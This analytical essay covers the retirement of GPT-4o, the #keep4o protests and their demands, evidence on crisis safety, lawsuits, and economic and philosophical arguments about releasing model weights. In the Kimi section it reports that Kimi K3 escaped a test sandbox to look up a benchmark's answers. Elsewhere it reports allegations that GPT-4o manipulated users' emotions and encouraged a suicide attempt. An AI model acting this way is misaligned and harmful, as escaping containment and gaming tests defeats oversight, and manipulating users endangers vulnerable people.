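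On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. In late September, some of them noticed that another model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that a new safety system was routing individual messages on sensitive topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. ChatGPT would name the active model only if a user asked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that OpenAI had announced this kind of routing at the start of the month. Many users, however, learned of it from the answers they received.

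On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models had become warmer and easier to adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) cites chief executive Sam Altman's August 2025 promise of "plenty of advance notice" and his statement that October that there were "no plans to sunset 4o."

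Campaigners also disputed the 0.1% figure. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. Free users could not select GPT-4o, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who had the choice. If 5% of users had paid plans, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

Software developers could keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to its models. The end dates below come from the January announcement and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which the company updates as it retires models.

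| Version of GPT-4o | Notice given | End date |
|---|---|---|
| The version in ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| May 2024 snapshot (API) | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots (API) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a model that the provider promises not to change while offering it. The version that matched ChatGPT was chatgpt-4o-latest, and Wu found that OpenAI never made a snapshot of its later form. So after February, anyone who paid for API access to get their old companion back got an earlier model than the one they missed.

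OpenAI is due to shut down the last two snapshots three months after giving notice. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gives no reason for the shorter notice, and a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

### What the protesters asked for

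Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts according to rules Wu had written. The 57,419 posts clear enough to classify included 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 27,560 that made a specific claim.

Among the posts with a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, and 31% its style or the quality of its answers. Users' rights came up in 29% and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. The claims were less personal:

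| What the post asked for | Posts | Share of posts with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions and answer for them | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restored or continued access | 11,613 | 42% |
| An end to routing and other interference with the model's behavior | 5,746 | 21% |
| More control over which model they use | 5,463 | 20% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 3,203 | 12% |
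| Long-term preservation or independent use, including open weights | 976 | 3.5% |

A post could make up to three claims, so the shares overlap. Wu had not finished checking the classification. On a sample of 200 posts, five AI models and one human researcher agreed fairly well about the reasons, but nobody had run the same checks on the claims. The figure of 976 may also be too low because Wu's rules did not treat hashtags as evidence of a claim, so a post that asked for open weights only through #OpenSource4o would not be counted.

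The petitions show a similar preference for access. By October 11, 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930 signatures, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. A petition for the model's weights had 472.

These numbers count only the people who asked for weights, who may be far fewer than those who would have benefited from them. Someone who wanted access might have been just as happy using GPT-4o on a third party's servers. But a release would have done little for the 46% who wanted OpenAI to account for its decisions.

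*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read the posts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person told OpenAI that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another, who used GPT-4o in a creative business, called its sudden loss "a huge blow". A third wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

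Lai studied public posts rather than interviews and warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for an audience. The study also found that users who described the change as forced on them wrote more often about their rights. Lai claims only an association, based on matching words in posts, but the #keep4o movement cites the finding as proof that the protest was a "mathematically predictable" reaction to coercion.

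Both kinds of user had built something around GPT-4o that did not transfer to its successor, as Replika's customers had with their companions. The business owner had built a way of working, which a later model could disrupt even if it scored better on every test.

### The requests for the weights

*Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025), the oldest of these petitions, began on August 23, 2025, during the first protest. It asks OpenAI to release the weights so that people can "preserve & patch locally". The petition presents GPT-4o as assistive technology, especially for neurodivergent people such as those with autism, and argues that removing it without offering an equivalent may be disability discrimination under US law. In its testimonies, a caregiver describes a depression lifting, and a volunteer teacher describes using the model as an "interpreter" for students who do not speak.

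The #keep4o movement also surveyed 604 people. Among those who used GPT-4o for accessibility, 47% reported that their therapist viewed this use positively, and none reported a negative view. Campaigners collected both the testimonies and the survey answers, so people the model had harmed were unlikely to contribute. This evidence makes it credible that GPT-4o helped some people a great deal, but it can't show how often that happened.

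The campaigners disagreed about what to ask for:

- *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 1, 2026, asked for the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research license, "with appropriate safety measures".
- The movement's press release of February 10 demanded weights for text only, for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.
- In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked for the version from March 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. If OpenAI had not decided whether to release it, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete it.
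- On October 7, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release. OpenAI would adopt a policy for all retired models and publish only the finished weights of GPT-4o, keeping its training data, methods and internal tools secret.

The license would matter a great deal to ordinary users. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but Damore's petition cites estimates of 200 to 500 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they would need 100 to 250 GB of memory, far more than a typical laptop has. Most people would therefore need a third-party host. The Apache license would let any company offer the model, while a non-commercial license would probably stop hosts from charging for it.

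The coalition argued that a release would be safe because in August 2024 OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. But these ratings cover what the model might do on its own or help someone do to others, not whether long conversations with it might harm a lonely or suicidal user, which is what most of its critics fear.

BlueBeba accused OpenAI of treating GPT-4o as too outdated to keep but too valuable to release. Both can be true, since a company may no longer need a product but still not want competitors to study it. QbitAI reported on October 11 that OpenAI had not replied to the campaigners' requests for the weights. Three days later, OpenAI announced the end date for the last GPT-4o snapshots.

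### The evidence of harm

OpenAI began to report weaknesses in GPT-4o while subscribers could still use it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) stated that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer it was trained to avoid.

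Two months later, OpenAI published more detailed comparisons in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists judged over 1,800 answers that GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 gave to difficult messages. OpenAI reported that the newer model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance.

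OpenAI sells the newer model, and it also chose the cases and defined what counted as undesired. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Most people would accept the company's standard for suicide, but its standard for emotional reliance is more open to dispute. In one example of a good answer, the model gently recommends talking to other people to a user who prefers talking to AI. A #keep4o supporter might see that answer as an example of what is wrong with the newer model.

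In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, outside researchers Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether the newer models really were colder. They put three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, running each conversation five times. An automated judge scored each of the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
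|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but those in crisis recognition and advice safety were not. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o gave safer advice during panic attacks, scoring 9.68 against GPT-5-mini's 7.64. Replacing GPT-4o therefore improved crisis recognition but made advice less safe.

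Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. Their data do not establish this, because they did not ask any users. All three models scored near the top of the scale for empathy, which leaves little room to detect a difference, and the judge may not have measured what people missed. They also used the API and one of the smaller GPT-5 models, while paying subscribers had larger ones. Their result on crises is more convincing because OpenAI's clinicians found something similar by another method.

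Lawsuits make much graver allegations. According to QbitAI, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, July 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death.

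Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more cases in San Francisco on October 16, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

A complaint gives only one side's account, and a court would have to separate the model's influence from other influences in the person's life. Not every suit is evidence against GPT-4o, either. The woman with epilepsy died in 2026, possibly after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and her parents' complaint is about dangerous medical advice rather than attachment.

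### What a release would have changed

Open weights would have preserved some, but not all, of what satisfied users valued in GPT-4o. If the first novelist had used GPT-4o, she could have kept getting the same blunt comments on her chapters for as long as any third-party host offered the right version of the model. She would have lost ChatGPT's memory of their earlier work, which is not part of the weights, and a text-only release would not have included speech. People who valued a shared history would have had to rebuild it from saved chats, if they had any.

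She would also have depended on someone choosing the right version to preserve, because users who want "GPT-4o" do not necessarily want the same model. The Austrian-led coalition wanted the March 2025 version, which predates the flattering update, but a careless archivist might have saved the April version instead.

Vulnerable users would have lost the protections that run on OpenAI's servers, including the routing, the filters that block dangerous answers and the reminders to take a break. They would also have missed later additions, such as the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI trained GPT-4o itself to refer people to hotlines, so that behavior would have come with the weights, at least until someone fine-tuned it away. A responsible host could build substitutes for the missing protections, but an irresponsible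 one could train the model to flatter people more, since flattery may keep them paying.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If 100,000 people had moved to other hosts to keep using GPT-4o and the same rate applied to them, about 150 would have had such a conversation each week with the model that handled those conversations worse. The people most attached to GPT-4o would have been the most likely to move, and nobody has measured whether their risk is above or below average.

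But keeping the weights private did not move all of these people to a safer model. Damore's petition promises instructions for building replacements from other open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3. The marginal risk of releasing GPT-4o's weights depends on how it compares with the models its former users talk to now, some of which may have weaker safeguards. Suddenly losing a model can also harm users, judging by the distress that followed similar changes to companion apps.

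Releasing GPT-4o's weights would have saved OpenAI the cost of running the model, as BlueBeba pointed out. It also would not have stopped OpenAI from concentrating on the models most people use, which the company had said retiring old models let it do. However, competitors could have studied GPT-4o and sold it to OpenAI's former subscribers. Families in court could have argued that the company was distributing, without filters, a model that its own clinicians had found worse in a crisis. Any of these reasons might explain OpenAI's silence.

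### Whether informed adults should decide

When OpenAI announced the retirement, it also promised a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults". Campaigners could fairly ask why that principle did not cover the choice of model. An adult who has read the evidence and wants GPT-4o for her drafts takes the risk mainly on herself, whereas someone who keeps a model that helps with break-ins puts other people at risk without their consent. She may also know better than OpenAI whether the model is good for her, because an average over difficult test cases is weak evidence about how it affects her own life.

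This is a good answer for her, but OpenAI could not have limited a release of the weights to people like her. The lawsuit by the 15-year-old's family concerned a minor. OpenAI estimates users' ages in most countries and can apply stricter rules to minors, but anyone able to run downloaded weights can use them, whatever their age.

Even an adult who consents to GPT-4o's risks may later be too ill to judge its answers. Someone with bipolar disorder might choose the model while well, knowing that it is worse at recognizing a crisis, and then talk to it during a manic episode. He could prepare by choosing a host with a crisis filter that he cannot switch off, or by asking a friend to check on him. Open weights allow such safeguards but don't require them, and the people who most need them may be the least likely to set them up.

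It is harder to decide how much weight to give users' attachment to a model. Every hospital wants a model that misreads doses to be corrected, but many GPT-4o users wanted to keep something close to the warmth that OpenAI associated with unhealthy reliance. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead people to oppose its retirement, which would make the protest a symptom of that reliance. An OpenAI employee known as Roon was cruder, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping that it "dies soon".

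If every objection counts as a symptom, users can never show that a correction was a mistake. Lai's business owner really did lose a working tool, regardless of how the model affected other people. But liking a model is only weak evidence that it is good for the person using it. The users who tried the April update liked it too, and it was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI could have compromised by keeping GPT-4o for verified adults, with routing switched on for crises, but many protesters would have refused. In the #keep4o movement's survey, 79% of those who used the model for accessibility said routing had made it harder or impossible to use, so the movement asked for a "Safety Waiver" that would let adults decline routing. With a waiver, OpenAI could still have withdrawn the model from everyone if it proved more harmful than anyone knew. Users would have had to trust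 the company not to withdraw it for other reasons, and many no longer did after two removals in six months.

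## What irreversibility does to later choices

As long as OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights, it can publish them later, but it could never undo that. This matters for the claim that keeping a copy protects human agency, because agency includes the ability to correct past decisions.

Environmental economists have worked out what people give up by taking an irreversible step early, and political theorists have asked why anyone would take one on purpose. Their answers conflict, mainly because the two groups make different assumptions about how well people will decide later.

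### The value of waiting

The economic theory dates from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. They described a benefit of waiting that ordinary cost-benefit analysis had missed. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) retells Arrow and Fisher's example of an authority deciding whether to open a redwood forest to loggers. If it spares the forest this year, it can still allow logging next year, but if it allows logging now, it can't bring the forest back. If the authority also expects to know more next year about what the forest is worth, sparing it now has an extra advantage, because the authority can still act on what it learns. Economists call this advantage *quasi-option value*.

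The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose a provider has a new model that people will use for two years. The numbers here are invented and combine the benefits and losses to everyone. Released weights yield 3 a year, because holders can adapt the model and rely on it, while hosting yields 1 a year. There is a 20% chance a serious flaw appears at the end of the first year. If the weights have been released, the flaw causes a loss of 20 in the second year. If the model is still hosted, the provider patches it with no loss.

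- Releasing now yields 3 in the first year and 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1 in the second, for a total of 2.
- Hosting for both years yields 1 + 1 = 2.
- Hosting first, and releasing only if no flaw appears, yields 1 + (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) = 3.6.

If the choice had to be made today, releasing and hosting would be tied. Waiting is better than either. Compared with releasing now, waiting lowers the first year's result by 2 but raises the second year's expected result from −1 to 2.6. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for business investment, that a firm should act now only if the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting.

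Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes quasi-option value as a difference. If R is the second year's result with the weights out, H is the result with the model hosted, and E is the average over what might happen, then

quasi-option value = E[max(R, H)] − max(E[R], E[H])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. Here the difference is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6. The difference is never negative, since a provider can ignore useless information, but it can be zero. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

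An irreversible step can still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which people then weigh against its costs as usual. In the example, releasing now is worth 6 − 0.2c, where c is the loss the flaw would cause, and this exceeds 3.6 whenever c is less than 12. A flaw that made the model write dull chapter comments would cause a far smaller loss.

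### Whether the provider will keep its word

So far the example has assumed that the provider will release the model if no flaw appears. Suppose instead that, with probability r, it withdraws the model after the first year and never releases it. Waiting is then worth 1 + 2.6(1 − r), and releasing now wins if

c < 12 + 13r

| Chance that the provider withdraws the model (r) | Value of waiting | Releasing now wins if the flaw costs less than |
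|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 15.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.65 | 21.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 |

If the loss from a flaw is 20, releasing now is better only when r exceeds about 0.62. Distrust of the provider therefore strengthens the case for an early release, but if the loss is more than 25, even someone certain that the provider will withdraw the model should prefer one year of hosting to releasing it now.

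Estimating r requires judging how far to trust promises. When xAI published the weights of its older model Grok 2.5 in August 2025, Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow within about six months (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). Six months later, when asked on X whether this would happen, he answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026). The repeated promise is mildly reassuring, but a user who wanted to keep Grok 3 still had to rely on Musk's word.

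Moonshot AI made a more precise promise about Kimi K3.1 Pro. It put the model on its own services on October 23, 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the full weights would follow by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they did.

A fixed release date makes r small, but it can also make waiting pointless. Those twelve days had quasi-option value only if Moonshot would have broken its promise after finding a serious flaw. A provider could keep most of the value of waiting by promising to publish on a certain date unless the model fails specified tests. Users would then have to trust whoever ran the tests, because a provider that regretted its promise could find a reason to fail the model.

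### What the two-year example leaves out

The totals don't show who gains and who loses. If the loss from the flaw were 10, releasing now would come out ahead, 4 to 3.6. The novelist with the laptop would get some of the gain, while the loss might fall entirely on patients whose hospital someone broke into. A person could accept every number in the example and still object to releasing now for that reason.

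The example also covers only two years. If people used the model for ten years and the flaw caused a single loss of 20, releasing now would be worth 30 − 4 = 26 and waiting would be worth 24.4. Releasing now comes out ahead because a provider that waited and found the flaw would withhold the weights for nine years to avoid one loss. But if the flaw caused a loss of 20 every year after the first, releasing now would be worth −6. A vulnerability that hospitals patch after the first wave of break-ins is like the single loss, while the abuse images that people make with Stable Diffusion 1.5 are more like the yearly one. The yearly benefit is also unlikely to stay at 3 for a decade, since newer models will outperform the released one.

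The loss of 20 should also cover only the release's marginal risk. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by asking how soon different groups would get an equally capable model some other way, such as by theft or from a foreign developer. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. Commey treats the waiting time as random, with a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

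e^(−λt)

With rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year. If the model were equally useful to both, a release would then add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'. If only well-resourced attackers exploited the flaw, the release would account for about 39% of the loss of 20, or 7.7, and releasing now would be the better choice.

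Opportunists, by contrast, would never steal or build a model but would download one, so they gain nearly the whole ability from a release. If they caused most of the harm, the loss would stay close to 20 and waiting would be better. Commey's fuller version compares four ways of releasing a model. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of assumptions tried.

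Waiting can also give defenders time to repair their systems, as well as bringing new information. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that gives a new model to defenders first, leaving attackers one generation behind. This approach did better than immediate public release across the range of costs examined. In Commey's model, such a head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. A maintainer who can ship a fix in a week might finish in time, but a hospital that installs patches twice a year would not.

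Withholding weights can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein makes the general point about climate policy, where there are irreversible losses on both sides because the money spent cutting emissions can't be recovered. Similarly, a scientist who can't rerun an experiment this year without the weights can't get that year back. Sunstein also describes a second kind of irreversible loss, that of something unique, such as a species, which people don't value on the same scale as money. The GPT-4o user who wrote of a dead friend was describing this kind of loss. The provider can still bring back a retired model, unless the last copy of its weights has been deleted. Neither publishing the weights nor deleting every copy can be undone, but storing them privately keeps both options open, as long as somebody can hold the provider to it.

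### Reasons for binding oneself

The theory of quasi-option value assumes that whoever decides later will know more and use that knowledge well. In the *Odyssey*, however, Ulysses gives up a later choice because he knows he would make it badly. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him.

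The social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard illustration of *precommitment*, or binding oneself in advance. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains Elster's definition, people commit themselves when they do something now that leaves them fewer alternatives later than they would otherwise have had. In his chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster grants that people usually do better with more options and looks for the exceptions.

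Releasing weights fits the definition because the provider gives up the option of withdrawing the model everywhere. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) distinguishes strategic precommitment, which aims to influence other people, from nonstrategic precommitment, which guards against one's own later conduct. A provider could have either motive. Customers may be more willing to build on a model that nobody can take away, and the founders may fear what the company will do under new owners or when short of money.

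Binding a decision-maker makes sense when its later judgment will predictably be worse, but not when it will predictably be better. Both can be true of the same AI provider. Next year it will know more about the model's flaws, but it may also be under more pressure to cut costs.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an adapted lecture on self-binding, Pelc (2026) asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they can tell, because everyone knows beforehand what the Sirens' song does to people. OpenAI's customers had more trouble judging the company's change of mind when it retired GPT-4o after Sam Altman had said it had no plans to. The decision might have reflected what OpenAI had learned about the model's answers in a crisis, the cost of running it for few users, or both. A commitment that stopped OpenAI from retiring the model to save money would also have stopped it from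 retiring the model because of those answers.

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast only until his ship passed the Sirens, but a provider that releases weights because it distrusts next year's management can't take them back when better managers arrive.

### Whom a release binds

Elster later had doubts about applying the story to politics. Many writers have described a constitution as a society's way of binding itself against its own unwise decisions. Elster's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, explains that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses, besides having himself bound, put wax in his rowers' ears.

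Another example from the book supports Seip better than it supports self-binding, because a king binds himself and someone else bears the consequences. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who defended laws that even a king cannot repeal and cited the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel. In that story, officials target Daniel by persuading King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but the king. Daniel keeps praying to his God. Darius wants to spare him but cannot repeal the law, so Daniel is thrown into the lions' den and survives only by a miracle.

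A release of weights also binds people other than the provider:

| Who | If the model stays hosted | After the weights are out |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Can change, withdraw or release it | Can publish a new version but not withdraw the old one |
| The novelist with a laptop | Uses whatever version the provider offers | Can keep, alter or delete his copy |
| A user who needs a third-party host | Uses whatever version the provider offers | Can choose among hosts, if any still offer the model |
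| A patient whose hospital intruders attack | Can press for a correction that covers every user | Can press for better defenses, but not for a correction of every copy |
| A legislature | Can stop the model everywhere and later allow it again | Can regulate hosts and punish misuse, but not retrieve every copy |

Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that a release gives far more people a choice, including the novelist and thousands like him. But it also removes choices that work only if they cover everybody, which are the kind the patient and the legislature need. The patient did not choose to give up anything, so from the patient's point of view the release is not self-binding.

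Constitutions face a similar objection. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be compatible with a founding document that pre-empts the consent of later generations. A constitution's defenders can at least reply that elected representatives often helped write it and that most constitutions can be amended. A company can release weights without a vote, and no one can amend the release.

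But hosting doesn't rest on consent either, since nobody asked the patient about the hosted model. Later consent could still take effect with hosting, because a court or legislature can order a change for everyone. The value of this depends heavily on how well courts and legislatures work.

### A harmless old model

Suppose a provider is about to retire a four-year-old model that was mediocre when it came out. Millions of people have used it, researchers have tried to misuse it, and anyone can get better models with open weights. A few thousand people, including the first novelist, still prefer it.

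The provider would learn very little from another year of hosting. If the chance of a serious flaw is 1% and its harm would be 5 because other models offer the same help, releasing now is worth 5.95 and waiting is worth 3.98. The risk of withdrawal is also high because the provider has said it will withdraw the model. Release is the better choice under both theories, since the provider loses almost no useful control and the people affected face hardly any consequences.

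Establishing that the model is harmless is the difficult part. Its record comes from a service with filters and monitoring, so the provider would first have to test a version fine-tuned for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The model's age alone doesn't show that it is harmless either, since the fears of GPT-4o's critics had little to do with how capable it was.

### A model with a flaw nobody has found

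Now suppose the model is new and has a serious flaw that every test has missed. The provider can weigh only the chance that such a flaw exists. Whether it should wait to release the weights depends on how likely hosting the model is to expose the flaw.

Suppose a year of hosting would reveal a serious flaw, if one exists, with probability s, and the provider releases the weights if it finds none. The plan in the two-year example is then worth 3.6s. This equals the original 3.6 when s = 1 but falls to 1.8 when s = 0.5, which is worse than either releasing at once or hosting for both years. Hosting first is therefore the best plan only if it would expose more than about 56% of serious flaws. Otherwise, finding no flaw in the first year gives false reassurance, and the provider should keep hosting or find a better test.

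Ordinary use will probably expose a model that misreads doses. It is much less likely to expose abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, because the provider's customers can't freely retrain the model. The best evidence of those abilities may come from people who have the weights.

Fisher and Hanemann discuss a similar problem with oil. Sometimes only drilling can show whether there is oil under the seabed, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But a few exploratory wells may be enough, so this doesn't justify building the whole oil field at once. A developer can likewise give the weights to a limited number of testers under contract. They would probably find the most common faults, but not everything that thousands of strangers would find, and a tester might leak the files.

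In August 2026, the month after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the model drew scrutiny for escaping from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The finding came too late to affect Moonshot's decision to release K3, though the company could still use it in training K3.1 Pro. Fisher explains that information about an irreversible project is valuable only because the decision-maker can still postpone the project.

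### A provider facing a hostile takeover

The case for binding a provider is strongest when the provider expects to lose control of its own decisions. Suppose a government with no respect for courts or elections will probably seize the company within months. The government could then withdraw the model from its critics, or have the model report what they write. The company's current managers have good reason to distrust whoever will run the service next year, just as Ulysses distrusted what he would do when he heard the Sirens.

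In the two-year example, withdrawal made the second year worth nothing, but a captured service could be worse than nothing. If it did harm worth 3, waiting would be worth 3.6 − 5.6r, where r is now the chance of a takeover, and releasing now would be better once r exceeded about 0.29 instead of 0.62. Commey's model also includes political capture among the possible one-time costs of hosted access, although the baseline sets those costs at zero.

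A release would end the government's exclusive control of the model and let people abroad keep an unaltered version, but the government would still have the model because it would seize the weights along with the company. People inside the country might need hardware or a host that the government could block. Every other hostile government would also get the model, as would people who break into hospital computer systems. If the model has a flaw that does 100 units of harm, releasing it now is worth −14, a larger loss than the −2 from a takeover that is certain to happen.

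Someone also has to decide whether the government is hostile, and a company is not a neutral judge of the authorities that regulate it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights the day before the June 2026 order, people who thought the order a legitimate precaution would have seen the company as putting itself beyond the law. Seip's remark applies here, because a provider can present a release as a limit on its own power when it mainly limits a legislature's.

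If the model is dangerous, the managers could instead delete the weights before the takeover. That would bind the company just as permanently. The novelist would lose his model, but no one, including the new government, could use it against the hospital's patients.

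## Whether open weights give people power over AI providers

The copy of the model on the novelist's laptop protects him from Alibaba's decisions but gives him no influence over them. If the company changes its models or goes bankrupt, he still gets the same comments the next morning. But he can't make Alibaba explain a change or publish a model that is better at dialect.

Richard Stallman, Albert Hirschman and Philip Pettit each asked what people lose by depending on someone more powerful. Their answers lead to different judgments of what the novelist's copy is worth.

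### Control of one's own computing

Stallman started the free software movement in the 1980s so that people could control the programs they run. In *Who does that server really serve?*, he extends the argument to programs on other people's machines. He objects to using a company's server for a job that people could in principle do with their own program, such as translating a letter or commenting on a chapter. Editing Wikipedia doesn't count, because it is a joint project.

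Someone who runs a program on her own computer at least has a copy of it. If it runs on someone else's server, she can't inspect or keep it, and the operator can "silently impose changes" in how it does her work. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 closely fits that description because it included hidden limits.

In an email about language models, Stallman (2023) left open whether weights are more like data or a program. He wrote that either way, they are part of what controls the system's behavior, so developers should release them under a free license.

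He also counts a rented server as the user's own if the user chooses its software. By that standard, a hospital that rents chips to run Kimi K3 controls its computing, but customers of a third-party host don't. This is true even if all the host's software is free, because the freedom belongs to whoever operates the server.

Stallman's Free Software Foundation argued at FOSDEM, a conference for free-software developers, that users need free training data and the ability to retrain a model from scratch, as well as the weights. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain K3. The novelist doesn't need to, since he wants his model to stay as it is, but someone trying to remove a bias that came from the training data might need to.

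A more serious problem is that this argument applies to the intruder as well as the novelist, because a criminal using his own machine is also doing his own computing. The foundation even rejects "responsible AI" licenses, which prohibit listed harmful uses, as unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Stallman's essay is mostly about tools like text editors and photo software, which seldom endanger strangers. It gives people a good reason to want control of their tools, but no way to decide which tools are safe to give to everyone.

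### The threat to leave

The economist Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). A company has more reason to listen to a complaint if it knows the customer could leave. Ramakrishnan argues in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* (2026) that open weights limit providers' prices and power by giving AI buyers "a credible right to exit".

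The strength of the threat depends on what leaving would cost. Take a hospital that gets $300,000 of benefit a year from a hosted model and pays $100,000 for it, so it comes out $200,000 ahead. An open-weight model would be worth $240,000 to the hospital and cost $120,000 to run, which leaves $120,000. Moving would cost $60,000, or $20,000 a year over three years. The provider can therefore raise its price, or make the service worse, by up to

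200,000 − 120,000 + 20,000 = $100,000 a year

before the hospital would do better to leave. If someone releases an open-weight model worth $290,000 to the hospital, that margin falls to $50,000. The hospital benefits without downloading anything, because the provider can now take only half as much advantage of it.

A rival provider with a closed model could have the same effect. Open weights add an alternative that remains available if all the closed providers raise their prices, or if a single government order applies to all of them.

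An alternative model, however, is little help to someone who wants a particular one. Users who missed GPT-4o could cancel their subscriptions and try other models, but only a release of its weights would have let them leave OpenAI and keep GPT-4o for good.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. He found that competition from trucks had not improved Nigeria's state railway. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so they no longer had a reason to protest, and public money covered the railway's losses.

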